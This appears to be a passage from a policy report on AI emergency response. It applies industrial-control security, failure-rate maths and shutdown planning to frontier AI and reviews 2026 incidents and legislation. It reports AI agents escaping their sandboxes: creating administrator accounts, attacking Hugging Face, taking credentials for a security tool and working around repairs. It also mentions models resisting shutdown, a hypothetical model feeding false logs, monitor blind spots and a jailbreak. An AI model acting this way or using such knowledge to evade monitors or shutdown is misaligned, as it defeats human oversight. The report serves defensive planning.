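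The main security standard for these sites is IEC 62443, from the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A site's owner first divides its equipment into zones. *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide from the industrial security company Dragos, defines a zone as a group of systems with the same security requirements, and a conduit as a group of communication channels that connects zones. The owner then assesses the risks, sets target security levels (unrelated to RAND's) and chooses measures to meet them.

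Many owners base their zones on the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. Sensors, valves and motors are at level 0, and the controllers that drive them are at level 1. Level 2 has the screens from which operators supervise one process, level 3 has systems for the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the company's office networks. NIST recommends firewalls that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so a level 4 office computer can't contact a level 1 controller. A buffer zone usually separates the plant from the office. Managers who want production figures get them from a server in the buffer zone, without connecting to the plant. The owner can also install a data diode, which lets readings leave the plant but blocks incoming commands.

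Somebody who takes over an office laptop therefore has to cross several boundaries to reach a valve, and may be noticed at each one. NIST points out that the boundaries do nothing about movement within a zone. It also says that sites vary considerably in how they treat outgoing traffic, and suggests making the rules for it as strict as those for incoming traffic. This advice is especially relevant to AI because the threat may start inside.

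Many sites lack even basic separation. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or no passwords, should never have been on the internet, and shared a network with unrelated equipment.

### A safety system with one job

A chemical plant's main controller constantly adjusts flows and temperatures to keep production going. A safety instrumented system has a much simpler job, which is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. If the pressure in a tank gets too high, for example, it closes the feed valve regardless of what the main controller is doing, without having to diagnose the cause. The automatic shutdown of a reactor works on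 the same principle.

The safety system has to be separate because the main controller may have caused the emergency. If both rely on one pressure gauge and the gauge sticks, neither will react. Owners traditionally kept the safety system physically separate and air-gapped. NIST notes that some newer products combine the two systems or let them communicate. This gives operators more information but may give an attacker a path from one system to the other.

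Engineers also design equipment to fail safe, so that a fault leaves it harmless. A cyberattack can trigger this response too, for instance by cutting off communications. NIST therefore advises owners to decide in advance how much disruption the equipment can tolerate before it stops. Otherwise, an attacker who only wants to halt production can use the safety system to do it.

### What the failure rates mean

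IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). If a system rarely has to act, its level depends on how likely the system is to fail when needed. *SIL 3*, a guide from the supplier Heating and Process, also expresses each level as the factor by which the system reduces risk.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
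| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years. With a SIL 3 system, a dangerous pressure should get past the protection only once in 10,000 to 100,000 years.

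These probabilities describe random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. The standard covers design mistakes with separate rules about how engineers develop and test the system, because nobody has useful statistics on undiscovered flaws.

Owners often rely on several barriers, whose combined failure rate can look extremely low. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100, and fail independently, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in a million. But real barriers may share a power supply, a software library or a careless administrator. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 1,000.

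Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they call the shared fraction beta. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard, includes an annex on estimating beta. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared fraction would cut it to about 1 in 2,000, so finding what the barriers have in common is usually more useful than adding another.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each try independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the barriers really did fail together only once in a million tries, that chance would be about 0.1%.

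AI lets attackers make many attempts quickly. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a consultancy's article, describes a hacking group that used an AI tool to attempt 2,900 sign-ins a minute across more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. At that rate, 1,000 attempts take 21 seconds across all the organisations, or about 13 hours against any one of them if they are spread evenly. A sign-in tests only one barrier, so the comparison is rough.

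Even the 63% figure is too optimistic about the defence if the attacker is looking for flaws. A failed try often reveals something about the barrier, so the next one is more likely to work. An attacker may be able to buy the same equipment and practise on it unobserved. An attack that works once will probably keep working until somebody repairs the flaw, whereas a random fault gives nobody a repeatable way in. The attacker will also look for a shared cause that could make several barriers fail, and can strike while one is down for maintenance. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, even in control systems built to tolerate faults.

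The calculation leaves out detection, which helps the defender. Suppose each failed try has a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds about 9% of the time. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. But detection helps only if defenders act on their alerts, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after getting alerts.

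### Three attacks

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm probably came in on a portable drive or a contractor's laptop. It then altered the controllers' instructions so that the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. How far this delayed Iran's nuclear programme is disputed.

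The operators were unlikely to notice the sabotage from readings that came through the controllers the worm had taken over. A separate speed sensor, wired to its own display, might have exposed it. The worm later spread to about 100,000 computers worldwide, though it did little on machines that weren't connected to the equipment it targeted.

MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes how malicious software called Triton targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical refinery in 2017. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), the software could replace the controllers' safety logic without exploiting any inherent flaw in the product. The attackers had reached a computer that engineers used to program the controllers. A key switch on each controller could have blocked changes, but staff had left it in the programming position. NIST now advises keeping such keys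 in the "Run" position except during programming.

The attack failed because the attackers made a mistake. According to a press article republished by InfoSec News, a flaw in their code triggered a safety shutdown in June 2017, which staff blamed on a mechanical glitch. The owners called in investigators only after more systems tripped in August, and the investigators found the attackers' software. The controllers run three processors in parallel and compare them, and a failed comparison led to the August shutdown. The redundancy helped, but more careful attackers might have given all three processors the same working code. They could then have disabled the protection and used the main controller to cause an explosion or a toxic release.

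On December 23, 2015, attackers used stolen credentials to take over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on industrial security, reports more than 50 affected substations, while Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* reports 30. The attackers also damaged the devices that operators needed to close the breakers remotely, cut backup power to control rooms, and flooded a call centre with calls.

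Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*, a law firm's summary of a report by North America's grid reliability body, notes that the utilities' operations remained constrained for a long time afterwards. The utilities took much longer to restore computers they could trust. The manual controls were valuable because no stolen password could operate or disable them.

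The attackers had studied the Ukrainian networks for about six months. AI may shorten this stage considerably. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports an experiment in which the consultancy Booz Allen ran AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and got from a compromised outer boundary to a control network in just over 16 minutes. A laboratory is simpler than a working utility, so this doesn't show that an AI could repeat the Ukrainian attack that quickly. But it now looks unwise to rely on attackers needing months to learn an unfamiliar plant.

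### Keeping a failure small

Grid operators expect some failures to get past their barriers, so they also prepare to limit the damage. If a large power station suddenly stops, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid may collapse. Load shedding prevents this by cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect preset blocks of customers without instructions from a control centre.

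On August 9, 2019, two large generators in Britain stopped within moments of each other, and relays disconnected about a million customers. Power was back within an hour. But the low grid frequency had shut down some trains, and many needed a technician to restart them, so passengers were stranded for hours. Automatic shutdown is of limited use if nobody has planned how to restart the equipment.

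Load shedding also works only against the failure its designers planned for. When Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, the main problem was excessive voltage. Load shedding activated but couldn't stop the collapse, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further.

Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators plan for a "black start", a restart without power from the grid. A few stations, often hydroelectric, can start on their own. They power a line to the next station, and operators build up small working areas, reconnect customers in blocks, and join the areas together. If operators reconnect too much at once, the grid may collapse again. Spain needed more than 15 hours to restore its transmission network.

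Operators can also run equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine, but many organisations could not do so for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

Stock exchanges use trading halts, or circuit breakers, to give people time to think. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day, but a 20% fall closes the market for the day at any time. Because the thresholds are public and automatic, no official has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

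A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt, and the market closed early twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended the rule.

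### AI inside the control room

AI is also a new source of failures, because many operators now use it to run their plants. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. The document concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The models may invent plausible readings, and their reasoning is hard to audit.

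CISA and its partners suggest having the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into the plant. An AI that predicts when a generator will break down can work this way, since it needs sensor readings but not control. Where an AI does influence control, the agencies want a person involved and preset points at which the plant goes back to ordinary automation or manual control. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. This is sensible advice because the operators' screens were wrong during Stuxnet.

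The guidance describes two problems with human supervision. A fault in an AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before anyone notices, and staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over. Regular practice without the AI helps with the second problem, but no amount of practice lets people react in milliseconds, so a fast process still needs an automatic safety system that doesn't use the AI. The guidance is voluntary, and it acknowledges that existing AI standards are mostly written for office computing.

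### What an AI data centre can use

Zones suit a data centre quite well. A developer can put the stored weights, the computers that run models, the agents' sandboxes and the staff's ordinary computers in separate zones, and treat any shared service as a conduit that needs its own protection. Monitoring the traffic will be harder than in a factory. Industrial traffic is repetitive, according to NIST, so anything unusual stands out. AI researchers run new experiments all the time, so their normal traffic keeps changing.

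A data centre's power and cooling equipment needs its own zone. NIST warns that attackers can target the systems that control generators, backup power and cooling, and the attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid did interfere with backup power. If a developer plans to cut the power in an emergency, a model must not be able to reach the controls for doing so.

A separate safety system is also practical when it has something simple to measure. For example, a device could cut a connection if outgoing data exceeded a limit. It should have its own meter and switch, and changing the limit should require someone to turn a physical key at the device. A data centre is easier to stop safely than a chemical plant, because halting a computation doesn't leave a tank full of reacting chemicals. But no gauge measures whether an agent is exceeding its instructions, so such a system would miss many harmful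 actions.

Safety integrity levels transfer less well. A SIL 3 rating for the switch would measure how reliably it works when its meter reaches the limit, but not how often a model can do harm while staying below the limit.

Common-cause analysis is more useful, particularly for AI monitors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre issued voluntary guidance for AI developers in October. The agencies advise developers not to rely only on AI to restrain AI, and to put controls at every layer, including the software around the model, the host computer and the network. Earlier that month, METR's president had told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor AI, because there is too much data for people to read.

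A developer could estimate how much two monitors' failures overlap by testing both on the same staged attacks. If each misses 1 attack in 100 and their failures are independent, about 1 in 10,000 should get past both. If 1 in 200 gets past both, half of each monitor's failures are shared, so the second monitor only halves the risk. Two versions of one model may well perform this badly. A model paired with a simple rule that blocks forbidden connections should do better, since an argument that gets an attack past the model has no effect on the rule.

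A developer can also decide in advance what to disconnect, as grid operators do. It might first stop experimental agents that have network access, and keep its monitoring and a hospital's service running for as long as that is safe. A preset number of blocked connection attempts could trigger an automatic pause, much like a trading halt, although an agent that knew the number might stay just below it. Recovery could work like a black start. Staff would first rebuild a small set of computers they trust, then reconnect the rest in stages and check each stage before starting the next.

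## How would a running AI system be shut down?

No single switch would shut down an AI model, although journalists and legislators call the ability to stop one a "kill switch". A model may be running in many places at once, and its agents can leave programs and stolen passwords behind. A developer has a real shutdown capability only if it has tested that it can stop the model and keep it stopped. This takes several steps, each of which leaves something running or intact on its own.

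### What each act stops

| Act | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End inference | The copies that responders know about | Programs the agents started elsewhere, stolen credentials, unlisted copies |
| Cancel credentials | Access to systems that check those credentials | The model, and any credentials nobody knows about |
| Cut network links | Contact across the boundary | Agents on either side of it |
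| Halt training | Further changes to the model | Every snapshot made so far |
| Lock away the weights | New copies started from that storage | Copies already loaded onto chips |
| Remove power | Everything on the affected machines | Stored weights, machines on backup power, other sites |

Most of these actions can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and that someone other than the model's developer may control a particular switch. The software company Salesforce already sells a narrow kill switch for business agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the switch can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's entire account, and it also blocks the agent's credentials.

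*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) puts disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid last on a ladder of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise. It may not work, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A sudden disconnection can also disturb the power supply to other users. In August 2026, 404 Media reported that the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre dropped off the regional grid.

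The order of these steps matters because a running agent can react to them. If responders cancel a stolen password first, the agent may switch to another. But if they stop the agent and forget to cancel the password, another agent that finds it can use it. On July 19, one of OpenAI's agents created an administrator account at 16:48 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 but didn't delete the account until 00:55 the next morning. Ten days earlier, agents had obtained access tokens valid for a year.

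If an agent is trying to escape, it probably makes sense to cut its outside connections first, so that nothing more can leave, and then to end inference. The weights should be locked away soon afterwards, because the software that manages large clusters often restarts jobs that stop unexpectedly. The next steps are to revoke credentials and then to stop any training that builds on the same model. Cutting the power is best left until last, partly because it erases evidence in the machines' memory. If a chatbot is giving customers dangerous advice, however, ending inference comes first and the network links hardly matter.

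Each of these steps depends on a list of copies, as OpenAI learned when it found a forgotten snapshot days after the supposed shutdown. The developer may also be unable to stop a copy that is on the list. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The developer has no control over that copy, and the AI feeds the firm false logs, so the firm sees no reason to act. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so there are many more places where such a copy could run.

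### An hour to respond

OpenAI's August 2026 rules can be used to estimate roughly how quickly a developer could act. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, the 30-minute limit for ruling out a real problem starts after that notification.

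That makes an hour, but the hour does not cover the whole response:

time to a stop = time before the monitor notices + up to 30 minutes + up to 30 minutes + time to carry out the pause

The first term could be seconds or weeks. The last term depends on the list of copies and on tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type across the company. OpenAI was still developing those tools in August.

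If the 12:03 alert on July 19 had triggered these rules, they would have required a pause within an hour, by 13:03, well before the agents read the company's stored secrets at 14:43.

At 04:35 on July 11, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and within 29 minutes they had posted some of the company's production credentials on their message board. A monitor that can take an hour to notify someone might have been too late, even if it noticed the upload immediately. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory experiment were faster, at about 16 minutes. An hour is soon enough only if the monitor catches an early step, such as an agent's first attempt to get online. OpenAI thinks its current monitor would have caught one in July.

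### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

Staff can't shorten the hour much, because someone has to wake up, log in and make sense of what may be a very long transcript. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert within a short time. In August, OpenAI said its eventual aim was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

There are reasons besides speed to automate shutdown. A company that stops a model loses money and falls behind its competitors. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that incentives discourage using a kill switch even when it is trivial to build. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Some models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, so the mechanism should not depend on the model's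 cooperation.

The main argument against automating shutdown is the disruption false alarms would cause. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. That makes 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the monitor also catches one real emergency a year, only 1 alarm in 3,651 is real.

Even so, an automatic pause may be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra harm done while people investigate a real one, and C the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping at once is better on average when

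p × L > (1 − p) × C

If L is $50 million and C is $5,000, p has to exceed about 1 in 10,000, which it easily does even for this poor monitor. If a needless stop costs $1 million because hospitals rely on the service, p has to exceed about 1 in 50, and the monitor falls far short. These figures are invented, but they suggest that developers should automate shutdown for research runs well before they do so for public services. The calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may start to ignore or disable an alarm that is nearly always wrong.

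Automatic shutdown makes the response faster, but it doesn't help with emergencies that the monitor misses. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in every run. Current monitors may well be better.

### Accidents and adversaries

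Gruetzemacher argues that whether a shutdown should be automatic or ordered by a human depends on what has gone wrong. In an accidental loss of control, nothing is trying to defeat the responders. For example, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as in a stock market crash. Separating the systems ends the danger, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that are set in advance, trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts.

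In an adversarial case, the AI is working against human control and will adapt to whatever responders do. In such a case, Gruetzemacher recommends that responders escalate deliberately, get authorisation from more senior people for each harsher step, and relax a step only after verifying that the threat is gone.

Both kinds of response come in three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre, Class 1 measures affect cloud regions or national networks, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. Responders should use a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, since a false alarm there could be catastrophic.

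Responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing. OpenAI's incident was far milder than the ones Gruetzemacher has in mind, but it had features of both kinds. No human or machine planned the first message board, yet the agents later worked around the repairs. OpenAI in effect treated the problem as an accident by repairing the service and quickly resuming its tests.

Within one company, it seems safer to assume there is an adversary until the evidence shows otherwise. If there isn't one, the company loses some days of research, but if the company wrongly assumes there isn't one, the incident can start again. This reasoning doesn't extend to Class 2, where the response might kill people.

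### Chips that need permission to run

A stop order has to reach every machine, and anyone who blocks it can keep the machines running. Engineers can instead design chips that run only while they keep receiving permission. Such chips "fail closed", meaning that a cut cable or a jammed signal also stops them. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute.

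*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, set out a detailed proposal of this kind. Each advanced AI chip would contain a security module that checks for approved, up-to-date software and a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the module would block the chip if the licence lapsed. CNAS mainly wanted to make smuggled chips useless. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough, because existing security features were not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

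The length of a licence determines how useful it is in an emergency. If licences last 30 days and the issuer stops renewing them, a chip runs for another 15 days on average. With a one-minute licence, the chip stops almost at once, but a one-minute failure of the issuer's computers would also stop every chip that relies on the issuer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that instead cover a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down. An agent could then keep running for longer by using its chips sparingly.

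Licences are also an imprecise way to stop a particular model, since they control the chip and not the software on it. Responders who didn't know which chips a model was using would have to withhold licences from all the chips it might be on, which would also stop everyone else's work on those chips.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding licences to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year, though physical tampering could defeat them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small licence checkers into each new chip, so that an attacker couldn't unlock the chip by disabling one. Each checker generates a new random number that the licence must match, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Ten thousand checkers would need at most 400 million transistors, a very small share of those in a modern AI chip.

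Nvidia has introduced much more modest measures. In December 2025 it announced software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A year later, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. Location checks help responders find a chip but don't stop it from running. The industry has resisted even mandatory tracking. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says a trade group that includes Nvidia called such rules "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's own representatives privately told a congressman that they could comply.

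### Drills and restarts

A developer can test its shutdown procedure with drills. For instance, managers could start a harmless model, hide an extra copy of it on a little-used server, and time how long staff take to stop both. They should do this without warning and at weekends, when all three of OpenAI's reported alerts came. The drill should end with a search for leftover accounts and programs, since these can remain active after staff receive a message that the job has stopped.

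Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a limited "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders verify that the threat is gone. After the July incident, OpenAI paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research. A significant number of jobs were still paused on August 18. This gradual restart was expensive, but much better than the quick one on July 7.

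### When people depend on the model

The July shutdown was fairly easy in one respect, because OpenAI's products stayed available. Stopping a popular public model would be much harder. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for losing the models they use. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages might keep a second one ready, preferably from a different developer, because responders may have to stop older and newer versions of the first model too. Staff still need to be able to sort the messages themselves. The same goes for a utility that uses a model to schedule repairs.

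Developers can make a shutdown easier by running essential services on separate computers with separate credentials. A model can also be slowed down instead of fully shut down. A bill before Congress would let the government order either, as James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

### An attacker at the switch

A switch that can stop a model used by thousands of hospitals and businesses is an obvious target for extortionists and hostile states. Chip licences would make an attack more damaging, because someone who took over the issuer could stop a country's AI chips or keep licensing the ones that responders wanted to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that the chips could require authorisation from several parties. This makes licences harder to forge, but it may also let any one party stop the chips by refusing to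 sign.

A model might also attack the switch. Colgan and colleagues warn that it could compromise the computers that carry a shutdown order. On July 19, OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The shutdown controls therefore need their own network and logins, which no model can reach, and someone on site must be able to disconnect the machines by hand.

The number of people needed to use the shutdown switch should depend on how much damage a wrongful stop would do. One person on duty should be able to pause a research run, since an intruder who paused it would only waste some computing time. Stopping a service that hospitals rely on, or restarting a model after an emergency, should take at least two people.

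## Who declares an emergency, and what may a government order?

A developer can stop its own model whenever it chooses, but a government needs evidence of an emergency, the legal power to act, and an official who may use that power. In the United States, all three were in dispute during 2026.

### No agreed threshold

Officials can order an evacuation when a river reaches a certain height, but RAND's 2025 study of preparedness for loss of control of AI found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks also differed on how staff should escalate a risk.

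Detecting an emergency was difficult, partly because specialists disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were the best guide. Governments relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and published models could run where nobody was monitoring them. RAND warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. A government that waits for certainty may therefore act too late for its orders to have much effect.

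RAND recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, consider making incident reports compulsory, and protect employees who raise concerns. It also recommends that developers write down their escalation rules and practise them. Such rules might have helped OpenAI on June 27, when its responders let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert.

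A useful threshold for declaring an emergency would probably be based on events that responders can confirm within minutes, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a system outside its task, rather than on a model's intentions, which nobody can confirm that quickly.

### Reporting an incident

Legislators have done more about reporting than about response. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

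The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would be hard to fit into California's definition. It fits more easily into the EU's category for security breaches.

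To stop an incident, the official who reads the report still needs the authority to act, staff who understand the report, and a plan. The reporting deadlines are also too long for an incident in progress, since OpenAI's agents went from their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access in under 13 hours. Most of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

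Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident. The same supplier's mistake gave models from both Anthropic and Meta internet access, so an early report about one incident might have protected the victims of the other.

### The June 2026 export order

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government took a leading AI model out of use within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.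 The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports conflicting accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known.

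Anthropic later gave its evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that every other model the company tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers.

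The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

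Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal authorities the letter cited. One was a regulation about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

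The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports a model when it lets a customer abroad use it. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

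Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also rest on the models' answers, which might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models, and the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not refer to particular answers.

Commerce might also argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. The closest precedent does not support this argument, because the rules for foreigners inside the United States restrict only source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct it from a finished program.

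The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. A company had sued over the order on June 23, but the controls ended a week later, and their legal basis remains uncertain.

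By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. It would have helped on June 12, when the two sides had no common way to judge the danger.

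Export controls are a poor tool for loss of control. They restrict foreigners' access, so an order like this one would leave American employees free to run a dangerous model on their company's computers. It would have done little about the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never released that model. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies for security problems and falls back on blunt ones.

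### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Rozenshtein argued that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the government meant to switch models on and off. On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would do some of this. Its drafters probably did not have the Hugging Face attack in mind, although the press linked the bill to it. OpenAI admitted to the attack on July 21, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything.

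The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

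The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Fable 5 did not exist in 2025, so it earned nothing that year and would fall outside the bill in 2026 if regulators counted each model separately. The bill does not specify whether they should. It also seems to miss a company that keeps its best model for internal use, as the SL5 security standard's drafters expect a developer close to automating AI research to do. The bill does not currently cover published weights either, as Lieu acknowledges in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

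Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department must consider a graduated approach when it writes the detailed rules. A company might first slow a model or reduce its computing power, then disable one of its abilities, and only later suspend it or shut it down. The company might also move essential services to a backup or an earlier version.

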